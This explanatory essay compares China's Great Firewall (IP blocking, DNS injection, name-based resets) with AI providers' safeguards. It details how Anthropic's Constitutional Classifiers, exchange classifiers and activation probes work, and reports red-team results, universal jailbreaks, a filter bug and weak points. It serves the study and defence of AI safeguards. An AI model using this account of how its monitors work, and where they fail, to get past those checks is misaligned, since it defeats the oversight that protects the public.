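# What the Great Firewall's IP blocking and DNS poisoning can and cannot tell us about filtering AI outputs

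## What is being compared?

The Great Firewall is China's system for filtering internet traffic that crosses the country's border. Its methods include IP blocking, which drops traffic to or from listed numerical network addresses, and DNS poisoning, which forges answers from the Domain Name System (DNS), the system that turns site names into such addresses. Companies that run AI chatbots filter users' questions and their models' answers, and they limit who may use the service by location, ownership or identity. In both cases, a controller puts a technical barrier between a person and some material. How far the comparison holds depends on where each barrier stands and what it acts on, which is easiest to see by following a single request to a website and then one to a chatbot.

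### A web request

Suppose someone opens a news site in a browser. Everything the browser sends or receives travels in packets, small blocks of data that each carry the numeric network addresses of their sender and destination. The browser starts with only a name, such as example.com, so it first sends a DNS server a query for the site's address.

*DNS Terminology* (2024), a glossary in the internet's technical standards series, distinguishes two roles for a DNS server. An authoritative server holds the records for a name. A recursive resolver, which is what a home computer or phone normally contacts, either replies from its cache of earlier answers or queries other servers until it has the final answer. If a false answer gets into the cache, the resolver repeats it to later users, which engineers call DNS cache poisoning. In DNS injection, someone on the network path sends a forged answer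 that arrives before the true one. Popular accounts often call both "DNS poisoning".

Once the browser has the site's address, it opens a connection to the site. Its packets pass through a series of routers, machines that read each packet's destination and forward it to the next network. The site's server sends the page back through routers too, but not necessarily the same ones. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) therefore point out in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, an Internet Architecture Board document, that a filtering device in a complex network may see only one half of an exchange. This is less of a problem for a country that routes its foreign traffic through a few gateways. Since 1996, China has required networks to connect to the outside only through state-provided channels. However, a filter at the border misses whatever users inside the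 country send to one another, as Hall, Aaron and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*.

Barnes and colleagues list eight ways to stop a request for a web page. Three happen at the endpoints, which are the user's device and the site's server. The device may never send the DNS query or the page request, or the server may decline to respond. Four happen in the network between them, where equipment can drop the query, the DNS answer, the page request or the page. The last happens at the DNS servers, which may give out a wrong address. Few parties can use all eight. A company that runs a website controls little besides its own server, while a government can make demands of the network operators in its jurisdiction. The Great Firewall's IP blocking and DNS injection both happen in the network, without the consent of the user or the site.

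### What an observer on the path can read

A network filter can act only on what it can read, and it can read less than it used to. Under plain HTTP, the web's original protocol, an observer can read the name of the site, the particular page and the text that comes back. Most sites now use HTTPS, which encrypts the exchange with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), so an observer without the right key can no longer read which page was requested or its text.

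Encryption usually does not hide the name of the site being visited. One server at one network address often hosts many sites, so the browser has to send the site's name for the server to present the right certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. The browser sends this name in its opening message, before encryption starts. Hall and colleagues list eight governments, including China's, that filter widely based on this name.

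In March 2026 the internet's standards body published a remedy, which Rescorla, Oku and colleagues set out in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*. The browser sends an outer message with innocuous values, and inside it an encrypted one that holds the real name. An observer then learns which hosting provider the browser is contacting, but not which of that provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues warn that this alone does not hide the destination, because an ordinary DNS query carries the same name in readable form and the server's address stays visible. Encrypted DNS closes the first of those gaps, at least to observers on the path. (The operator of the DNS server still reads the query.)

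| What travels | Plain HTTP | HTTPS | HTTPS with encrypted DNS and encrypted site name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site name in the DNS query | readable | readable | hidden |
| Server's network address | readable | readable | readable |
| Site name in the connection itself | readable | readable | hidden |
| Page address and text | readable | hidden | hidden |
| Size and timing of packets | readable | readable | readable |

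The server's address stays readable in every column because routers need it to deliver the packets. A censor who can read only the address can block either everything there or nothing. Blocking the address also blocks any unrelated sites that share it. This is a common form of overblocking, which means blocking material or users that the rule was not meant to catch. Censors sometimes accept overblocking on purpose. Hall and colleagues report that when an earlier method of encrypting the site name appeared, China began in 2020 to block every connection that used it, including innocuous ones.

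Users can also change what the observer reads by sending their traffic through an intermediate server. A proxy server relays traffic between the user and a site. A VPN (virtual private network) does much the same for all of a device's traffic, through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. In both cases the observer sees packets going to the intermediate server, and the site receives packets from it. Some blocking systems respond by blocking the addresses of known proxies.

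### A chatbot request

A message to a chatbot begins the same way, with a DNS query, an address, packets and a TLS connection. The encryption ends at the servers of the company that runs the service. An observer at the border may be able to tell that someone is using a certain chatbot, but the company has the full text of the conversation.

The company may not be the one that made the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer, who trains a model, from the deployer, who runs it for others, and the user, who sends the queries. Deployers often reach a developer's model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for how programs communicate with each other. For example, a customer-service assistant on a shop's website may send each message to a model that another company runs.

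Before any model is involved, the provider can check the network address the connection comes from, which roughly indicates the country. It can also require an account and ask the person or firm behind it for anything from an email address to identity documents. Ansari observes that such checks are easier to imagine for the few large customers who rent computers to train models than for everyday use, where requests are small, numerous and often generated by programs.

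The prompt is the text the user submits. An input filter checks it before the model answers, often with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. The filter is separate from the model that writes the answer.

That model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains in plain terms how it produces language. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Given "four score and seven", it should predict "years". In practice, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. To write an answer, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat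 on the lengthened text until the answer is complete.

A news article is stored on a server and has an address before anyone requests it, whereas a chatbot generates its answer during the request and can give different answers to the same prompt.

Further training turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant, and part of that training teaches it to decline certain requests. The model generates these refusals token by token, like any other output, so they don't require a separate filter. An output filter checks the model's answer before or while the user sees it. The provider can hold the text back until the check has finished, which delays the answer, or show the tokens as they are generated and stop if the classifier flags something, in which case the user has already read the beginning. Text that passes the filter returns to the user's screen through the encrypted connection.

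The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot as a model combined with other software, such as content filters and a user interface. An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can leave out the developer's input and output filters. The trained refusals come with the weights, but Rescorla notes that people can retrain a model to remove them with little loss of function, and that such versions are already easy to find.

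Users of a hosted chatbot can change only the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The packets that carry it look like those of any other prompt, such as a request for a recipe, and take the same route to the same address.

### Reach, user and content

A controller somewhere along these two paths can restrict three things: whether people can reach a service at all, who may use it, and what it may output. Barnes and colleagues similarly divide internet blocking by whether it targets services, endpoints or content. Their examples are a parental control that shuts off all web traffic, a web application that rejects connections from suspicious machines, and an office filter that stops employees from opening particular pages.

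Restricting reach, use and content each requires different information. Restricting reach requires only the destination. IP blocking and DNS forgery are of this type, and they apply to everyone behind the filter, regardless of who they are or what they meant to read or write. Restricting use requires facts about the person or company making the request. AI companies' access rules on location, ownership and identity are of this type. Some of these rules rely on network addresses, as the Great Firewall does, but the company checks where a request comes from, while the Firewall checks where it is going. Input and output filters and trained refusals restrict content, which requires the text itself.

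A user who gets no answer from a foreign chatbot can find it hard to tell why. The network may be dropping the packets, the provider may not serve the user's country, or a filter may have caught the prompt. An error message does not always reveal the cause. In *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*, Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) distinguish overt censorship, which informs the user of the block, from covert censorship, which causes misleading errors so that the user does not recognise it.

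The division is based on what a restriction acts on, which may differ from its purpose. A government that blocks a foreign newspaper's address presumably objects to the articles, but it acts on people's ability to reach the address, and that method determines the side effects. Barnes and colleagues give the example of authorities who seize a domain name because of certain illegal web pages and thereby also cut off email and every other service under that name.

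Both sides of the comparison also include more than one type of restriction. Besides blocking IP addresses and poisoning DNS, the Great Firewall has searched unencrypted traffic for forbidden keywords, which is filtering by content. Governments can also censor without interfering with the network, by pressing the companies that publish material to remove it. Hall and colleagues count this among the ordinary techniques of censorship. AI companies restrict both users and content. "The Great Firewall" and "AI filtering" therefore each cover several tools, and a statement that is true of one tool may be false of another in the same group.

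Loose comparisons tend to blur these distinctions. One example is the argument that people get round the Great Firewall, so they will get round any filter on a chatbot. It starts from a claim about reach, that the censor has left some route to the blocked site open, and ends with a claim about content, that the provider's safeguards mishandle some wording. Both claims may be true, but the first is evidence for the second only if the same cause is at work in both. The same condition applies to arguments that output filters will probably succeed because the Firewall has lasted, or that a classifier will reject harmless questions because an address block takes down innocent sites.

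People who design or regulate AI filters would like to learn from the long record of deploying and measuring internet censorship. The question is which of its lessons, if any, also apply to AI filters.

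## How does the Great Firewall block addresses and forge DNS answers?

The Chinese government has never published a description of the Great Firewall's design, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who send test traffic across China's border and study what comes back. According to *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021), the system reportedly grew out of the government's Golden Shield project of the late 1990s. It consists of centrally controlled filtering machines spread over the networks that connect China to the rest of the world. These machines use several methods, and IP blocking is the simplest.

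### IP blocking

A router forwards each packet according to a table of network addresses. If two entries cover the same address, the router follows the more specific one. A censor can therefore block a site by adding a null route, an entry for the site's exact address that makes the router discard packets sent there. The browser receives no reply and eventually reports that the connection timed out.

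Routers learn routes from one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, reports that China uses BGP to spread its list of blocked addresses as null routes, so nobody has to enter the list by hand on every router. The company describes the method as very cheap and easy to deploy. It also works on encrypted traffic, because the destination address stays readable. Hall and colleagues call IP blocking extremely effective, because users can get around it only by sending their traffic through another address.

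However, routers have limited space for such entries, at most a few thousand addresses according to Hall and colleagues. A large site may also be available at hundreds or thousands of addresses if it uses a content delivery network, a company that serves its customers' pages from many locations. The censor would have to list all of those addresses and accept that other sites using them would be blocked too. A site that moves to a new address becomes reachable again until somebody updates the list.

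### One query for a blocked name

Blocking by name avoids most of these problems, and the firewall can first do it when a user sends a DNS query. Suppose someone in China tries to visit rsf.org, the site of the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, using a DNS resolver abroad. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, 2025) uses this name to show what happens to the query.

The user's computer sends the domain name and an identification number in a single packet over UDP (User Datagram Protocol), which doesn't set up a connection first. Nothing in an ordinary DNS exchange proves who wrote the reply.

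At the border, a filtering device inspects a copy of the packet while the original travels on. Hall and colleagues explain that censors usually copy traffic with a mirroring switch or a fibre splitter so that inspection does not slow the network. Because the device sits beside the path, it can read passing packets and add new ones, but it cannot stop or change the originals.

The device extracts the name and compares it with the patterns on a blocklist. The pattern for rsf.org also covers subdomains such as x.rsf.org, but not xrsf.org, which is a different site. If the name matches, the device builds a reply by copying the identification number and question from the query, adding a false network address, and filling in the resolver's address as the sender. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the forged reply gives 31.13.91.33 as the address of rsf.org and lets the recipient store this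 answer for 236 seconds.

Meanwhile, the query reaches the real resolver, which sends the true answer. Both replies reach the user's computer, which expects only one and accepts the first. The forged reply usually travels a shorter distance. Hoang and colleagues looked up blocked names from a machine in China, using DNS servers abroad, and the forged reply arrived first more than 99.9% of the time. When they sent queries from the United States into China, it arrived second 11% of the time.

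The browser then tries to connect to the false address. Many of these addresses belong to foreign companies. Of the 1,781 false IPv4 addresses that Hoang and colleagues collected in 2020, 44% were Facebook's. None of the false addresses serves the requested site, so the user gets an error. Some other governments, such as South Korea's, direct users to a notice about the block. The Great Firewall gives no notice, which makes this covert censorship as Wendzel and colleagues use the term.

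### Injection and cache poisoning

The user in this example had chosen a resolver abroad. Most people use their internet provider's resolver, which in China is normally inside the country, so their queries to it do not cross the border.

For *Towards a Comprehensive Picture of the Great Firewall's DNS Censorship* (2014), an anonymous team found about 150,000 resolvers in China that accepted queries from anyone. The team queried them from inside the country for three blocked names every hour for two weeks, and more than 99.85% of the resolvers returned false answers. But when the team tested 42,849 routes between points inside China, it found forged answers on only 18.

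These results are compatible because a domestic resolver has to contact servers abroad to find the address of a foreign site. When that query crosses the border, a filtering device forges the reply. The resolver then caches the false address until its permitted storage time runs out.

The Firewall thus performs DNS injection, and cache poisoning is a consequence. Someone using a domestic resolver can receive a false answer even if nobody interfered with their own query. The same can happen outside China, because the devices also respond to queries that enter the country.

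In the 2014 test, 78 resolvers consistently gave correct answers. More than half of them forwarded their queries to public resolvers abroad, and nearly all the others discarded replies that contained known false addresses.

Hall and colleagues describe another method, "DNS lying", in which a government orders the operator of a resolver to give false answers, so nothing needs to be forged in transit.

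### What the measurements found

Because the Firewall responds to incoming queries, researchers can test from abroad whether it blocks a name. They send a query for the name to an address in China where no DNS server is running. Any answer must be forged, which shows that the name is blocked. An unblocked name gets no answer, but a blocked name can also get none if packets are lost or a device has too much traffic to process. The 2014 team put this error at 0.5% to 2%, so researchers repeat their queries.

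The earliest reports of forged DNS answers date from 2002, when all blocked names received the same false address. *GFWatch* (2021), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traces how the number of false addresses has grown since then. Researchers counted nine in 2010, 28 in 2011, 174 in 2014 and more than 1,500 in 2019. Using more false addresses makes it harder to recognise a forgery by its address.

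To locate the devices, the 2014 team used a counter that every packet carries. Each router lowers the counter by one and drops the packet when it reaches zero. The team raised the starting value step by step to find how far a query had to travel before it triggered a forgery. It tested about 1.26 million blocks of Chinese addresses, and forged answers came back from about 80% of them, in most cases from a point two or three routers inside China. Earlier studies had concluded that some devices were deep inside domestic networks, but the 2014 team traced them only to 16 networks at the border.

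The team also examined a single filtering node, a cluster of machines that share the work. Its forged packets contained numbers that rose in regular sequences, and each sequence came from a separate process (one running copy of the program). The team counted 367 processes. It then triggered pairs of forgeries from the same process one second apart and used the gap between their numbers to work out how many others the process had sent in between. Over two days the node sent an average of about 2,800 forged answers a second, and the rate varied from 1,100 to 4,000 over the course of a day. These figures are for one node, not the whole country.

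A single query can trigger several forged answers. For *Triplet Censors* (2020), Anonymous, Niaki and colleagues queried the million most popular websites every two hours from September 2019 to May 2020. They sent 2.8 billion queries and received 119.6 million forged answers. Some queries produced as many as three, which differed in technical details such as how long they could be stored, and the researchers used these differences to identify three kinds of injector. One acted on only 88 domain names, nearly all of which contained "google". Another covered almost 25,000 names, and the third covered about 23,000 of those.

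The three injectors' answers usually arrived within 0.2 milliseconds of one another, so the devices are probably in the same place. Two of the injectors occasionally stopped for a few hours, mostly during Chinese working hours, while the third kept running. Hoang and colleagues point out that sending several forgeries also makes it more likely that one arrives before the true answer.

Estimates of the blocklist's size depend heavily on which names researchers test. The 2014 team tested about 130 million names and found 35,332 blocked. It then shortened each blocked name to find the part that triggered the forgery, and identified 14,495 such keywords. More than two-thirds of the blocked names had expired registrations, so the censors evidently focused more on adding entries than on removing old ones.

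GFWatch, the platform that Hoang and colleagues built, tested far more names. From April to December 2020 it checked an average of 411 million a day, each at least three times. A machine in the United States sent the queries to two machines on different networks in China, neither of which could answer DNS queries. The researchers then tested the blocked names again from inside China. They found the same names blocked on both routes, which supports the view that the list is centrally controlled.

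In total, GFWatch tested 534 million names and found about 311,000 blocked. The researchers added random text before and after each one to discover how much of it the filter was matching. This reduced the list to about 138,700 base names, the shortest strings that triggered a block. (Some 41,000 of the blocked names appeared to be unrelated sites that happened to contain one of these strings.)

GFWatch searched a much larger set of names, so the almost tenfold difference between the 2014 and 2020 figures does not show that the blocklist grew that much. Only 1.3% of the base names it found were among the 100,000 most popular sites, so studies that test only popular sites miss most of the list. Repeated tests of a fixed set give a better idea of growth. Among the million most popular sites, the number of blocked names rose by about 10% over eight months in 2013 and 2014, and by 2.8% over the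 nine months that *Triplet Censors* covers.

Some additions to the list follow news events. Citizen Lab reports that the Firewall blocked the Cannes film festival's site from August 2021, after the festival decided to screen a documentary about the Hong Kong protests. Other additions take months. GFWatch began testing two sites with names related to COVID-19 in April 2020, but the Firewall did not block them until July and September. The researchers infer that the censors maintain the list both manually and with automated tools.

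### A leak from inside the devices

These studies had to infer how the devices worked from the packets the devices sent. Fan and colleagues had more direct evidence, because one of the three kinds of injector had a bug that exposed part of its memory. They called the bug Wallbleed, after Heartbleed, a similar flaw in widely used encryption software.

A DNS query gives the length of each part of a name before the part itself. For rsf.org, the packet contains a 3, the letters "rsf", another 3 and the letters "org". The injector did not check whether these lengths fitted inside the packet. If a length was too large, the injector read past the end of the query and could copy up to 125 bytes of adjacent memory into each forged answer.

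The researchers collected 5.1 billion such replies from November 2021 to November 2023. Although the injector forges only DNS answers, its memory also held pieces of web and email traffic, including cookies and passwords. To protect the people involved, the researchers had a program count these items without displaying them. They also sent marked packets across the border and later recovered some from the leaks, which proved that at least part of the leaked material was passing traffic. Nearly all the recovered packets were less than 1.5 seconds old, so this memory held traffic only briefly, though that does not rule out longer storage elsewhere in the system.

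The leaks also showed that each device ran several processes with separate memory, and the patterns in that memory matched Linux on ordinary computer processors. Fan and colleagues found that each process cycled through a list of false addresses in a fixed order, whereas earlier researchers had often concluded that the Firewall chose them at random. For one test name, the list had 592 addresses.

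A scan in August 2023 received leaking replies for more than 242 million network addresses. A sample of these included addresses in every province of mainland China, so the faulty injectors affected the whole country. A few thousand of the addresses were probably outside China, on routes that passed through its border networks.

The operators patched the bug in stages between September and November 2023. The last three stages came on consecutive days, each between 10 a.m. and noon Beijing time. The patch missed a variant of the bug, which they fixed in March 2024. An hour before that final fix, about 80% of the addresses that still leaked belonged to China's education and research network. Fan and colleagues think this network maintains its own part of the Firewall, using the same software but on a somewhat different schedule.

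### Later layers

DNS injection fails if the user gets the site's true address another way. IP blocking would still work, but it would also block any other sites on the same server. A filter that reads the site's name in the connection itself avoids both problems, and the Firewall applies one to any connection that gets past the DNS stage.

*GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) describes how the firewall breaks connections to blocked sites. A device tracks each connection from its first packet and looks for the site's name, either in an unencrypted HTTP request or in the readable opening message of an HTTPS connection. If the name is on the blocklist, the device sends three forged reset packets to each end. A computer normally sends a reset to break off a connection. The software at each end treats the forged packets as genuine and closes the connection.

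The Firewall used resets before HTTPS was widespread. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) recounts that Clayton, Murdoch and Watson studied them in 2006, when the Firewall used them to stop unencrypted traffic that contained forbidden keywords. Encryption hid the keywords but left the site's name readable, so the Firewall turned to filtering by name.

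After the Firewall resets a connection, it usually disrupts further connections from the same user to the same service for about 90 seconds. For roughly 1,000 names, the GFWeb study found that the Firewall dropped packets instead, for up to 350 seconds. A device that only inspects copies of packets cannot drop the originals, so some equipment in the path must be dropping them.

From February 2022 to September 2023, GFWeb tested 1.02 billion domain names from inside and outside China. It found that the filters for unencrypted web traffic, encrypted web traffic and DNS each use a different blocklist. The table gives the average number of base names on each list per month. The DNS figure comes from GFWatch, which was still running.

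| Filter | Where it reads the site's name | Response to a blocked name | Base names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | DNS query | Forged answer | 247,000 |
| HTTP | Unencrypted page request | Forged resets | 528,000 |
| HTTPS | Opening message of the encrypted connection | Forged resets | 24,000 |

Only about 7,100 base names were on all three lists for at least three months. Hoang and colleagues attribute the differences between the lists partly to the computing resources each filter needs. DNS injection needs the least because the device only has to read one query and send a reply. HTTPS filtering needs the most because the device has to follow a connection and interpret a longer message. The researchers guess that the HTTP list is the longest because that filter has existed for longer.

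The lists also changed with government policy on AI. After China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, GFWeb recorded new blocks on chat.openai.com, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and many sites with "GPT" in their names.

In April 2024 the Firewall began to filter QUIC, a newer protocol that many browsers use instead of TCP and TLS. QUIC encrypts even its first packet, which contains the site's name, but *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) explains that an observer can work out the key from the packet and the published standard. The Firewall decrypts these packets to read the name, which takes considerable computing power. Manning CICS, the computing college of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports that the filtering became much less effective even under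 moderate traffic.

The researchers also found that outsiders could misuse the QUIC filter to cut off traffic between computers in China and abroad. They reported this to China's national computer emergency centre in January 2025 and received no reply. In March, the Firewall stopped reacting to QUIC traffic from outside the country, but the weakness remained for traffic from inside.

Filters that look for site names do not work against proxies, so the Firewall also tries to find the proxies. Hall and colleagues describe active probing, in which the censor's machines contact a suspected proxy and try to communicate in the protocol that such proxies use. If the server replies in that protocol, the censor can block it. *CensorLess* (2026) lists China as the only country known to use active probing, although Iran and Russia also look for proxies by analysing traffic.

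Some proxies encrypt every byte so that their traffic has no recognisable features. In November 2021, according to a paper abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public archive, the Firewall began to detect and block this traffic in real time. It identifies the traffic by observing that it lacks such features, without first contacting the proxy.

The older methods remain in use. *Towards Automated DNS Censorship Circumvention* (2026) still found the Firewall injecting forged DNS answers. The Firewall also sometimes blocks far more than individual sites. On August 20, 2025, according to the monitoring group GFW Report, it blocked traffic on TCP port 443, which most HTTPS connections use, regardless of destination. The group called this an anomaly that caused massive disruption.

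Some filtering now also happens at the provincial level. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025) documents a separate system in Henan province that reads site names in web traffic leaving the province. In tests between November 2023 and March 2025, with a gap of several months, it blocked 4.2 million names at some point. Its blocklist differed from the national one and changed more often. A foreign site that won't open in Henan may therefore be blocked by the provincial filter, the national one, or both.

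## How do AI companies filter what a deployed model says?

AI companies also use several barriers in sequence, but unlike a filter at the border, theirs have access to the full text of every conversation. The four main barriers are trained refusals, input filters, output filters and account-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across a user's conversations. Most of what companies have published about these barriers concerns a few subjects where detailed help could do great harm, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

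### Trained refusals

A trained refusal can fail because a jailbreak acts on the same model that is supposed to refuse. OpenAI tests this layer by running jailbreak prompts without the full set of filters it uses in practice. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, withstood only 5.8% of a fixed set of prompts about high-risk biology. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, withstood 97.3%. On prompts about cyberattacks, the figure rose from 59% to 91.5%. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new training techniques made the model more robust.

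The new model's score on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of how it will handle jailbreaks that people write for it later. A score can also improve because a model refuses more requests in general, including legitimate ones. OpenAI notes that this may explain some of the improvement in GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

Outside testers have found that a model's trained refusals are not enough on their own. In tests for the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the outer safeguards were off. SecureBio reports that the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk biology prompts by combining trained refusals with separate filters.

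Because the filters are separate, a company can offer the same model with or without some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

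Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what content to allow or block. For example, the rules in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model uses these rules to write many examples of harmless and harmful prompts and answers. The developers then vary the examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new subject, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

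*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. Users could therefore read the text as the model wrote it.

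Anthropic tested this system with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week.

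One of the four used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. Developers worry about these most because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to attack than a real service because participants could see from an automatic grader whether they had succeeded, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

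A filter can also fail because of the software around it. In an earlier test, one apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error. The output classifier correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system still sent the user up to 128 more tokens.

### Reading the answer with the prompt

Each of the 2025 classifiers read only half of the exchange. An answer can look harmless on its own but be clearly harmful next to the prompt, and Anthropic's further tests found jailbreaks that exploited this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time together with the prompt. This design needs about 50% more compute than the old pair, mainly because the old output classifier was smaller.

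To compare the designs, the researchers offered outside participants money to break them, a form of red-teaming. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. To count as a success, an answer had to score at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers classed a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

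Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but both vulnerability counts are small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would come up about one time in four.

The time participants needed also suggests an improvement. They found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the old design, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found only one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

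### A cheap first stage

The researchers then reduced the computation needed by putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Because the larger classifier can clear a false alarm before the user gets a refusal, the smaller one can flag far more traffic than the system could reasonably block.

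The cost depends on how expensive each stage is and how much traffic reaches the second. In an earlier study of cheaper filters, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give this formula:

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of checking one exchange at the first and second stage, and f is the fraction of exchanges that the first stage passes on. In the 2026 system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average cost of an exchange is:

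1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The two stages together cost 43% of what the larger classifier would cost to run if it read everything. The first stage accounts for 33.3 of those percentage points, or about 77% of the total. The researchers also switched to newer models and more efficient software, and the resulting system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier.

One risk of this arrangement is that anything the weaker classifier lets through never reaches the stronger one. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of their methods got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

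However, the paper reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would therefore overstate how well the system resists the most capable attackers.

### A probe inside the model

Because the first stage made up most of the cost, the researchers looked for a cheaper one. They found it in calculations that the main model already performs. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

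zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sum zₜ is a score, and the function σ converts it into the probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, and higher scores mean a higher probability. The researchers got the best results when the probe read the activations of every layer.

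A probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The score at a single token is unreliable, because one alarming word can occur in a harmless text. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, which are the current one and the 15 before it:

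z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and each of the 15 before it scores −2, the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of about 20%. The token that scores 8 would give more than 99.9% on its own. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is about 88%. The probe therefore reacts more to a run of moderately suspicious tokens than to one extreme token.

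The researchers tried several window lengths and found that about 16 tokens worked best. In live use, the system updates a running average with each new score, so it only has to store one number.

Training the probe was also a problem because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, a probe trained in the ordinary way would learn to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

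To avoid this, the researchers gave each position in the text a training weight proportional to e raised to its averaged score. Low-scoring positions, such as those in a harmless opening, then have almost no influence on training. If the probe gives a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, that mistake counts heavily. This suits a filter that works while the user is reading, because a single flag is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

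The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than alone.

### The final system

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. A separate classifier then scores these, and the system combines the two scores:

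final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran this system as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. In a shadow deployment, the system's decisions are normally recorded but don't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, but this figure does not show how many of the flagged queries were harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation when it protects Claude Opus 4.

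Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four designs, with the old pair's compute set at 100.

| Design | Relative cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
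| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that security improved, because the final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single finding. The researchers also changed the tests for the last two designs. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria.

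The first row describes Anthropic's later version of the old design, which is why its refusal rate is well below the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. The final system refused about a third less often than that version, but slightly more often than the two designs in between.

### Filters at OpenAI and Google

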